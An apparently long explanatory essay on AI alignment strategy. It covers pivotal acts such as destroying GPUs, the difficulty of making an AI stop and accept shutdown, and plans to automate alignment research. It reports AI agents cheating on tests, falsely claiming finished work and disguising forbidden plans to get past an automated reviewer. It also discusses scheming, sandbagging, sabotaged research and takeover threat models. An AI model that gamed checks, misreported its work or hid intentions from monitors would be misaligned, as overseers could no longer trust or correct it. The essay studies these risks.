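Yudkowsky predicts that within two years of one group gaining the ability to destroy the world with AI, five more will have it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thinks an agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He concludes that someone has to use an early, powerful AI system to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one.

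### What makes a task pivotal

A pivotal task is one whose completion would end or long postpone the danger from other people's unsafe AI. The term comes from Yudkowsky's entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The entry defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread widely only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked up its meaning from context. A later edition of Yudkowsky's list, published by MIRI, uses the phrase "pivotal use" of AI instead.

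The Arbital definition is deliberately strict, to stop researchers from calling any vaguely helpful project pivotal. The Arbital page compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

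By this standard, curing cancer is not pivotal. Neither is an oracle that reveals only whether a theorem has a valid proof, since nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky would not count destroying every chip factory either, because people would rebuild them within a generation. Some readers object that a ten-year delay would be decisive if disaster would otherwise come within two years. How long a delay must last to be decisive depends on what people could do in that time.

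### Doing one thing and then stopping

Soares advises developers to aim the first general AI systems at "simple limited goals" that would end the immediate danger. The systems should then hand the future over to some process that can reliably work out what AI should aim for. He thinks giving the first such system all of human values would be prohibitively difficult, especially since its developers will probably be short of time.

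A limited goal is also hard to instil, as Yudkowsky's strawberry problem illustrates. An AI system has to put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical cell for cell, but need not match molecule for molecule. Copying a strawberry this closely is far beyond present technology, so success would show that the system was very capable. It would also show that developers could direct the system to a goal of their choosing. To then do nothing else, the system would have to be either willing to accept correction or very well aligned with what people mean by doing nothing.

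Stopping is difficult because an agent that wants the strawberries on the plate has reasons to keep acting. It could check its work again, guard the plate, or prevent anyone from shutting it down before it is certain of success. Soares thinks it would be easier to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, because that AI would never have to stop.

Some researchers think the strawberry problem is harder than the one developers need to solve. A system that cared about people would probably fail it, because it would not stand idle while almost two people died every second and other developers moved closer to building unaligned AI. Training may also make it unnatural for a system to copy one strawberry and then stop, because the habits that produced the first copy would tend to start up again and produce another. The first objection suggests that a safe system need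 not pass the test, but the second is also a problem for Soares's advice, because a system with a limited goal would have to stop when it had finished.

### The argument that no weak task is enough

Yudkowsky claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts". The AI system would have to be too weak to be dangerous even if it was unaligned, yet strong enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. And the task would have to be something that people could not already do without it. If H is the capability of a committed group of people working without the system, the task must satisfy

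H < U < D,

where U and D are again the usefulness and danger levels.

U must exceed H, a requirement that is easy to overlook. People who want to stop dangerous AI face opponents who are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. If people need an AI system's help to stop dangerous AI, that system must be able to do something they could not work out on their own. Yudkowsky believes any system able to do this would be above the danger level.

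His usual example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and says it mildly overstates the power a pivotal task would need. The system would have to design microscopic machines that could find the chips anywhere on Earth, which would be needlessly hard to align. At the other extreme, GPT-4 could improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments, but that would not stop another company from building a dangerous system.

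Yudkowsky sets a low standard for safety and would accept a system that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks such a system, unlike a weak one, would be safe only while people actively maintained the right conditions, as they must to keep a nuclear reactor core from melting down.

He also doubts that developers could train the system safely. They can let an AI fail millions of times at a game, but not at destroying GPUs, because people would notice. The system would therefore have to succeed, and stay aligned, in situations far from its training. He also doesn't think developers could give it only the abilities they want. In his analogy, nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. This is convincing for closely related skills, such as designing helpful and harmful molecular machines, but less so for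 distant ones, since O'Brien and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and observed no loss elsewhere.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the list, but in *On AGI Ruin* he is less sure that every pivotal task is so demanding. He thinks the fact that nobody has publicly named an easier one is only weak evidence that none exists, because anyone who found one would have good reason to keep quiet, and the people searching may share the same blind spots. He also doubts that rivals will always be within two years of the leader, who might have a hard-won insight or a much more competent team. A longer lead would give limited systems time for slower tasks that require less power.

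In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argues that a system able to do a pivotal task would be hard to keep from seeking power. He means a system that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. To do new science, it would have to concentrate most of its computation on the few questions that bear on its problem. Bensinger thinks that if a system is this strategic about its own thoughts, developers will find it much harder to keep it from being strategic about the outside world. For almost any difficult goal, a good strategy includes gaining resources and removing threats, and people are a potential threat.

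On this view, the danger lies in the plans as much as in the system. It would remain if the AI only printed instructions and people carried them out without understanding their consequences. Bensinger considers several ways of reducing it:

- Developers could train the system to stop thinking whenever it approached a dangerous topic. But nobody knows how to specify those topics, and in real problems they are entangled with useful ones.
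- They could limit how hard the system tries. That might make it too slow to be useful, and a system that made only a mild effort might still build another that made an extreme one.
- They could design an agent that accepts shutdown. MIRI tried to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about, and failed.

Bensinger presents this as the default outcome unless researchers make a breakthrough, and he does not claim to prove it. The argument is strongest for tasks that require original research across several sciences. It gives much less reason to worry about a system that only predicts how proteins fold, so it matters whether systems that narrow could accomplish any pivotal task.

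### Candidates

Leaving aside alignment research by AI systems, the most promising candidate tasks would give human researchers more time or ability, help governments verify an agreement, or protect the world against rogue AI.

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think as the person does. In Arbital's example, a system that cannot model human minds in any detail builds machines that scan the brains of 50 researchers. The copies then run 10,000 times as fast as the originals, doing 500,000 researcher-years of work in one year. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be rushed. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, prefers emulation to destroying GPUs because the copies could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene in a particular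 one before it did anything dangerous.

The scanning would probably require molecular engineering far beyond what people can do, and enough neuroscience to know which details of a brain matter. One suggestion is to keep the AI away from the neuroscience by having it design a machine that copies living tissue in general. People would test the machine on increasingly complex animals before using it on humans. The AI would need to know less about minds, but people would have to recognise a faulty copy themselves.

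Nobody can say with confidence how long a decisive task would take. One engineer argued in 2022 that devising a solution had been less than 1% of the work in the hardware and software projects they knew. The rest was building, finding faults and trying again. Standard electronic components normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some were then taking a year. Even a perfect design would not prevent mistakes in assembly, so the engineer expected any plan that depended on new machinery to take months or years. The same delays would slow a misaligned system that needed new machinery to take over, so the capability level at which a system becomes dangerous is somewhat higher than Yudkowsky assumes.

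Biological enhancement would make researchers more intelligent without copying them. Arbital counts it as pivotal only if the best enhanced people became significantly smarter than anyone alive today. An expensive treatment that added 5 IQ points and did not work reliably on people who were already very clever would not count. Much of the work is in genetics, where a narrow system could learn from data to predict the effects of genes. Doctors would still have to test whether a treatment was safe. If it worked only on embryos, the enhanced researchers would need around two decades to grow up. That is far too slow if rivals are two years behind, which helps explain why MIRI's leadership wants a global pause first.

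Tools to verify an international agreement would need much less general ability. A narrow system might help engineers design chips that reveal tampering, or search satellite images for hidden data centres. Each job stays largely within one field, and people could test the results. But the tools would stop nobody unless governments signed and enforced an agreement. Sceptics point out that the benefits of AI are large, that many countries and companies are competing for them, and that nobody knows exactly which systems to forbid. The treaty that restricted ozone-destroying chemicals came 13 years after chemists first warned about them, and those chemicals were much easier to replace than AI.

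Defences against rogue AI could protect people even if some developers refused to cooperate. Critch imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked how secure the internet would have to be. Even flawless software can be vulnerable to attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program changes protected memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. He also asked who would control the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused.

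The software part suits a limited system unusually well, because an AI could write a program along with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification. The emitters would need little new science. The hard parts would be replacing vulnerable equipment and persuading countries to accept the monitoring. The replacement would probably take years. Secure software would also give no protection against a system that persuaded people to help it.

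These candidates partly support Yudkowsky's claim. A limited system may be able to build verification tools and secure software, but both work only if the people they are meant to restrain cooperate. A developer could attempt emulation without that cooperation, but would need an AI that was superhuman in at least one very powerful field.

### Superhuman in one field only

Yudkowsky's list prompted an exchange about whether such a system could be safe. A sceptic expected any AI that could design working nanotechnology to also be far better than humans at hacking, and to understand its operators well enough to make plans about them. A more hopeful participant replied that this assumed the AI would learn all these skills together, and that developers might instead build a system that was superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than humans at any dangerous skill. The sceptic agreed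 that this might be possible, but said developers would have to monitor the system's internal state and shape what it learned, not just isolate it.

Others have argued that the system might need to know little beyond physics and chemistry. People could test its designs in simulations and isolated laboratories, even if they could never have invented those designs themselves. The filtering experiments are somewhat encouraging, but nobody has tried anything similar with a superhuman engineer. Michaud and colleagues found overlap between skills, which suggests it would be difficult.

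A narrow engineering AI also needs a specification. People can ask it for a machine that scans tissue at a certain resolution, but they cannot ask it to make the world safe from AI, because it lacks the knowledge of what that involves. Someone has to work out the complete plan, including how to get the machine built and used before a rival acts. The AI can stay narrow if people can do this. Otherwise, they need a system that can handle politics and human behaviour as well as chemistry, and Bensinger's argument applies fully to that system.

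### Whether the search for one task is a mistake

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch objects to AI companies even planning a pivotal act. He is concerned with plans to shut down competitors by force, for example by hacking their computers, destroying their chips or threatening them. He expects such plans to do harm long before a company could carry them out. Other organisations would stop trusting the company, and its staff would start to distrust one another. Rivals would fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead. If the company obtained a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could respond.

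Critch agrees that unsafe AI will probably cause a disaster if the world allows it, but he sees no reason why an AI company should have to prevent this alone. The company could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate those capabilities. He also agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers aren't planning to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes many acts by many institutions instead of a single act. He accepts that this would be harder to coordinate, but thinks it may be more feasible and less risky.

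John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, despite having both regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He expects AI to be harder to regulate because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. He also objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting every major government to act. He thinks a developer who aims to act alone is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than an effort to get those governments to act, even after other people react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the effects of intending it.

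Wentworth's estimate is a guess, and it may understate what acting alone requires. A team that destroyed the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government, and governments would start building new chips. To make the result last, the team would need to keep disabling new chips and defend itself against armies, or persuade governments to accept what it had done. Yudkowsky admits he does not know how to solve this political problem, although he considers it easier than alignment. Forcible plans therefore require a more capable system than the initial act alone would, which strengthens Yudkowsky's claim that such a system would not be weak.

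Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejected the idea of a single decisive act in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many modest ways, such as advancing alignment research, providing convincing evidence of the risks, and using opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow rapidly. The total effect could be large even if no single contribution were pivotal. In Arbital's card example, thirty changes that each raised the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 80%, although none of them would meet the definition of pivotal.

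Defenders of pivotal acts reply that a plan with more parts has more places to fail. They also argue that a company that refused to attempt a pivotal act might be unlikely to cause a disaster itself, but would leave the world exposed to one caused by the next company. They warn that if people treat the idea as shameful, they will be unprepared if it turns out to be necessary. Critics answer that the concept makes people focus on dramatic acts rather than gradual changes, such as persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. They trace much of the disagreement to how sudden each side expects progress to be, and how likely each considers a disaster if nobody intervenes.

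Christiano's approach requires much less of any single system. A narrow tool that finds security flaws, or an oracle that checks proofs about software, would be worth building even if it never stopped a rival. But together, these tools have to help enough before someone builds a system above the danger level. Tools that each save a few months could matter a great deal if the leaders are two years ahead of everyone else, but with a lead of a few weeks, they would matter only if governments held the rivals back.

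## What alignment research could a limited system do?

Many AI developers hope that the systems they build will help make later ones safe. A system below the danger level would do enough alignment research for people to build a slightly more capable system safely. That system would help with the next one, and so on. No system would have to perform a pivotal task, and nobody would need to know at the start how to align a superintelligence.

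In this plan, the usefulness level is the capability needed to work out how to make the next system safe. For the first system, this level must be below the danger level. Once later systems pass the danger level, their limited capability no longer keeps people safe, and safety depends on the earlier systems' research being correct.

### The minimal viable product

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a minimal viable product for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He thought people might never find a complete solution by themselves. A research system could work faster than people and try many more ideas, even if it were no cleverer than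 the best human experts.

The plan relies on people recognising good research when they see it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leike said he was optimistic partly because he finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one. People could ask for a million ideas and keep the best. He also expected a limited system to be enough. It would not need the open internet or the ability to act in the physical world, and it could leave out much of what it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful.

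In 2023, OpenAI formed a team to pursue the idea, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) set a higher standard. His minimal viable product is a system that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify. People could still review the research as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem.

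Carlsmith expects any AI system that could take control from humans to be capable of alignment research at this standard, partly because a rogue system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. That would put the usefulness level no higher than the danger level. One critic replied that a million fast-thinking copies of Stalin would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith granted that this might be true over some range of capability, but he did not consider it the main case. Even if he is right, the gap between the two levels may be too narrow for a developer to aim at.

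### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can judge its quality. Research is easiest to judge when its results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, AI agents look for training methods that reduce known failures such as deception and flattery, and fixed benchmarks show whether a method works.

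Most experimental research also needs interpretation. A developer could, for example, train several models to pursue hidden objectives and ask an AI system for a method of finding them. Because the developer planted the objectives, it knows the right answers and can test the method on models the AI system has never seen. Some of these models should have no hidden objective, so that the test also reveals false alarms. Good results would show that the method works on models of this kind. It is harder to tell whether the method would find an objective that arose by accident, but people can design further experiments to investigate that.

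A good score can mislead researchers if it measures only what a model says. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Carlsmith, trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid its cheating without removing it. The training would have seemed successful if they had counted only the expressed intentions, but they discovered the problem because they could also measure the cheating.

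Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of work because people have a good record of judging biology and physics, which also depend on experiments. Alignment researchers even have some advantages, since they can inspect and change any part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and can repeat experiments at the speed of a computer.

Limited systems could do much of the work in alignment research. An oracle could pick one of 1,000 candidate detection methods for people to test. A myopic agent could write the code and run the tests, since an overseer can usually see why each of these steps is useful. A narrow system might search a network's internal activity for patterns without being able to hold a conversation.

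The case for a general agent is stronger if people want the system to run a research programme for months and decide what to study next. Carlsmith suggests that the individual AI systems would still not need long-term aims. A critic objected that someone has to make sure the pieces add up to a workable plan, which is itself part of alignment research. Carlsmith answered that a system could judge a long-term plan in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy. That may be true of judging a plan, but coordinating months of work is closer to the job that Ngo doubted anyone could divide among separate services.

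### Research that a proof can check

An AI system might have to prove, for instance, that the software around a low-bandwidth oracle never releases more than 10 bits per answer. A simple program could check the proof, so people would only need to understand the theorem's statement.

Proving theorems is the best alignment work for a limited system because it doesn't require a general agent. A narrow theorem prover needs no knowledge of people or computer networks. An oracle could also write the proofs, provided that only a proof checker read them.

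But the proof would not show that 10 bits are harmless. Carlsmith observes that formal alignment research mostly contributes the formalisation itself, a precise mathematical version of a vague idea such as agency. A checker cannot verify that the mathematics captures the idea or that the assumptions hold. It would accept Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem, for example, even if the theorem's assumption about memory were false.

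### Research that neither can check

Some alignment research, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, consists of arguments that people can neither test nor prove when they need to judge them. Suppose an AI system has to decide whether the evidence about a new model is good enough to let it run a country's power grid. The decisive test would be to hand over the grid and see what happens, but people want to avoid doing that too early. They can only read the system's argument, look for flaws and ask others to do the same.

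Research is conceptual in this sense when there is no good way to check it, regardless of how much abstract thought it took. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual, because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual. For example, scheming was purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test parts of it.

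People have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone, as philosophy and politics show. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky points out that people interested in AI safety spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Both are human and, in his view, honest, so he expects arguments from an AI system that may be lying to be even harder to judge.

Conceptual research requires broad knowledge, which rules out most narrow systems, but it doesn't obviously require an agent. An oracle could write an argument about the power grid. In 2025, Carlsmith already found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. It would be hard to know whether to believe the oracle's argument, though a general agent's argument would be no easier to check. Myopic training and counterfactual oracles don't remove this difficulty, for the same reasons they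 can't settle whether a new model is safe to release.

### Using the checkable work to judge the rest

Carlsmith assumes that people will need a good deal of conceptual research before they can build superintelligence safely. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build his minimal viable product without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first making discoveries in physics. He proposes that people first automate the research that experiments can check, then use huge amounts of it to learn when to trust AI systems with conceptual research.

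Experiments could help people evaluate a system's work in two ways, by improving how they judge the work itself and by revealing more about the system that produced it. Information about the system helps because people judge work partly by its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect called Bob. The detective believes it partly because of the details and partly because Bob seems unable to invent so many. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

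People could judge the work itself using scalable oversight, in which AI systems help them evaluate things they could not evaluate alone. Two systems might debate a question while a person decides which is right, or a system might split a long argument into parts that are easier to check. Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they already know. In one of Carlsmith's examples, they keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

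Conceptual subjects need more ingenuity. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next. Carlsmith also suggests building a simulation of a simple civilisation and running it to check predictions about the civilisation's future.

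Researchers could study how the system generalises to learn more about it. For example, if they can mark answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. Automated researchers could run enormous numbers of these tests. They could also improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which might reveal whether a system is trying to deceive anyone.

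This would be valuable even if it never made conceptual research fully trustworthy. The weak point is the step from level 2 to level 3. A commenter on the essay noted that a model trained to recognise good alignment research may instead learn to recognise what looks good to humans. The two are the same at levels 1 and 2, where humans judge well, but differ at level 3, where nobody can see the difference. Interpretability might reveal which the model had learned, but only if the tools could distinguish two such similar aims.

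### Errors that nobody catches

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed argument that people will misjudge this research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that no system schemes, but argue that people could still end up with a convincing safety assessment of a badly misaligned system, even if every study behind it was correct.

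This could happen when studies share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance is at least 5%. These figures are invented, but AI systems doing research do have this problem when they share parameters and training data. It also affected Bengio and colleagues' estimate that dangerous predictors are rare.

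Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Some of these may be errors no person would make, such as giving a scheming test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would also have far more to read. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many such failures today by running the code.

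In other sciences, researchers can recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory. In alignment, people might already be using a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. The plan also repeats this risk with every generation. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one such error in 20 generations would be about one in three.

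### Systems that sabotage or hold back

Scheming makes this work harder. A scheming AI could plant flaws in its research that would not show up until long after review, or it could sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. Carlsmith notes that physicists never had to defend against this. Einstein could have kept his best ideas to himself, but it is less clear whether a team of Einsteins could have led the whole field to a false theory while other physicists were on guard against it.

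Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe research despite the threat of scheming. The systems might not scheme, which he finds plausible if they resemble the models of 2025. Developers might detect and prevent scheming. Or they might get useful work out of schemers by checking everything they produce and blocking their other options. He finds this last idea frightening and would accept it only until the research allowed developers to rule out scheming.

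Limiting a system can make it less likely to scheme. Much experimental and formal research seems to require neither the long-term aims nor the situational awareness needed for scheming, so a limited system could still do it. Work that people can check is also safer to accept from a system that might be scheming, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Checking does not prevent sandbagging, because people can confirm that a result is correct without knowing that the system withheld a better one.

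### Whether the research needs a dangerous mind

Yudkowsky argues, in an interview that Carlsmith quotes, that alignment research requires an AI system to work on many dangerous subjects at once. The system has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems could cause disasters. This is a serious problem for narrow systems, because a developer who filtered out everything about deception would leave the system poorly equipped to study deceptive models.

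Soares is more concerned about the kind of thinking that research requires. In a view he broadly endorses, hard research means repeatedly asking what one is trying to achieve and why. A system that asks this about its work may also ask it about itself, and conclude that it wants something other than what its developers intended.

*Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning*, an online discussion, adds a worry about incentives. If systems that use consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions for their outcomes) are better at alignment research, developers who keep the systems that do it best will be selecting dangerous planners, perhaps without noticing. One participant expects systems that can do the research themselves, rather than just assist, to arrive so late that people shouldn't plan around them.

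Another participant replied that people should ask how much of this reasoning is needed for 95% or 99% of the work, and gave the example of a system trained only to find proofs, much as AlphaZero was trained to play board games. This is a good answer for formal research, but it is less helpful if the last few per cent include deciding which theorems matter. In that case, people could make those decisions themselves and accept slower progress.

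Carlsmith answers that leading models have already read about all these subjects during training, so he considers the added risk of using them for alignment research worth taking. That is reasonable for a developer who already has a general model, but it gives up the protection of a narrow one. He also points out that the argument from hard research implies strong predictions about which science people can do with systems that don't scheme. Researchers can watch for scheming as models get better at science. Finding it would support Soares more than not finding it would count against him, since a successful schemer would leave no signs.

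### Whether results from weak systems carry over

According to the sharp left turn argument, alignment techniques will work in experiments and then fail on a system that generalises much further. No experiment can safely test the most important case, in which a system has a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith replies that people make reliable predictions about untested cases all the time. For example, before he hands Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him.

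The comparison is weaker than it looks. People know a lot about how humans behave with knives because billions have had the chance to use one, but no AI system has yet had a comparable opportunity to take over the world. Bob is also no cleverer than the people judging him, whereas a superintelligence might be able to manipulate the tests.

Carlsmith accepts that greater capability brings new problems, but thinks researchers could study a new system directly while it was still confined, especially if they only examined its internals. He also answers the claim that superintelligence, like a rocket, requires extremely deep understanding by pointing out that engineers got most of their understanding of rockets from research they could test. Engineers could also learn from rockets that exploded, but people may not be able to learn from such failures with a system above the danger level.

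His answers are more convincing for the minimal viable product than for superintelligence, because the product's capabilities would be much closer to those of systems people have already tested. Researchers can test part of this dispute by experimenting on current models, recording what they expect the next generation to do, and checking how often they are right. A long run of accurate predictions would support Carlsmith's view if progress stayed gradual, but it would be little evidence about a sudden transition, which Soares expects to come with few early signs.

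### Concepts in ordinary science

One critic objected to Carlsmith's optimism about experimental research with an example from neuroscience. The critic looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found answers of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy. The critic instead attributed the difference to an unstated false assumption in one study, apparently that the time a chemical takes to clear the gap between cells is the same as the time the cells take to reabsorb it.

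Noticing this takes conceptual judgement, and the critic expects similar mistakes in some of the alignment experiments that Carlsmith praises. Carlsmith agrees that ordinary science is full of conceptual judgement, but he defines conceptual research by how people can check it. Once someone suggests that the two studies measured different things, biologists can test the suggestion.

The critic still objected that people can usually verify an idea that an AI system says is missing, but can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. They would also have no direct way to know whether training had taught the system to find most of the important ideas or only a few. Carlsmith replied that companies face the same difficulty when they ask for a better network design, so they have a strong reason to solve it. The critic roughly agreed, but thought the solution might require AI systems quite unlike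 present language models, and that today's experiments would be a poor guide to those systems.

Wentworth had made a related argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compared developers to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with a plan's results. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting the next text. Their boss concludes that the model isn't lying and trusts the answer, although the model was not predicting the plan's results. Trial and error can't fix such a failure because nobody notices it.

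A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing one, since otherwise someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer thought cautious developers might get real help, but reckless ones would probably ask for reckless plans and follow them. Wentworth advised people to learn more themselves about aligning very capable systems, because even an incomplete understanding would make them better clients. The same advice applies to an overseer in MONA or the readers of an oracle's answers.

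### Whether there would be enough time

Even a successful research system could arrive too late. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system able to speed up alignment research would be close to one that could speed up AI progress even more, because experimental alignment research resembles other machine learning work. Speeding up both equally would not be enough. Suppose that at the present pace alignment research needs ten more years, while other developers will reach the danger level in five. If AI makes both ten times as fast, alignment research will take one year, but developers will reach the danger level in six months. To finish first, alignment researchers would need more than twice the speedup that capabilities researchers got.

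A limited system may well help capabilities research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities results are usually easy to measure, and that a failed training run costs money but the company can try again. One critic of Carlsmith imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward if it returned $1 billion and a year of checks found no wrongdoing. The owner would not need to understand how the system made the money. Nobody could reward alignment this way, because a catastrophic failure might leave no one to withhold the reward.

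Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that cheating and flattery also slow capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to prevent them. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power. But he thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. He also worries that data will be short, since alignment is a young field with few experts to learn from, and that companies will spend too little on the work. He therefore wants developers to hold back even if the automation succeeds, and a halt could give alignment research time to catch up.

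Companies could measure much of this by recording how far AI speeds up each kind of research. They would have to track conceptual work separately, because a large speedup in experiments could hide a lack of progress on questions that experiments cannot answer.

### Tests of whether people can judge the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments on the evaluation problem. Researchers could give an AI system the notes and code from a human project that finished after the system's training data ended, ask it to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the project's. They could ask AI systems to forecast events that depend on one another, to see whether they account for shared causes. They could also measure how well non-experts judge difficult research with different kinds of AI assistance, treating experts' verdicts as the correct answers.

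Another proposal would test the reviewers more directly. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. If the second team missed many, developers would have good reason not to rely on automated safety assessments. If the second team found nearly all of them, developers still wouldn't know how well it would catch errors that nobody had planted, made by a system more capable than any the first team had used.

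## What have AI systems contributed to alignment research so far?

AI agents have done useful alignment research on problems where a fixed test can score their work. In 2026, for example, they found ways to make small language models deceive and flatter people less. On open-ended research questions, agents completed the engineering but made little progress towards an answer.

### Repairing known failures

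The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's general models, ten known failures to repair, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents repaired much smaller models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

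For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results. The rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

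The score came from three to five public tests per failure. If a model scored b on a test before training and s afterwards, it had closed a fraction

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of c₁ × c₂ × c₃. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. When the researchers had agents work on a single test instead, the improvement did not generalise.

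For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations, where an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

The agents had therefore done more than fit particular tests. But a model a few times larger is a much milder challenge than the change in ability that Soares expects to break alignment. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

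Monitoring programs caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that chance would raise its score. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The researchers caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring itself.

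### The comparison with human researchers

The same study asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and the research team turned the proposals into code. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human proposal improved the model's results on every safety test without damaging its other abilities.

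The researchers warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents revised theirs over many rounds. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and random variation would make one method look better than the others even if all were equally good. The 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at leading companies may have more time and resources to develop an idea.

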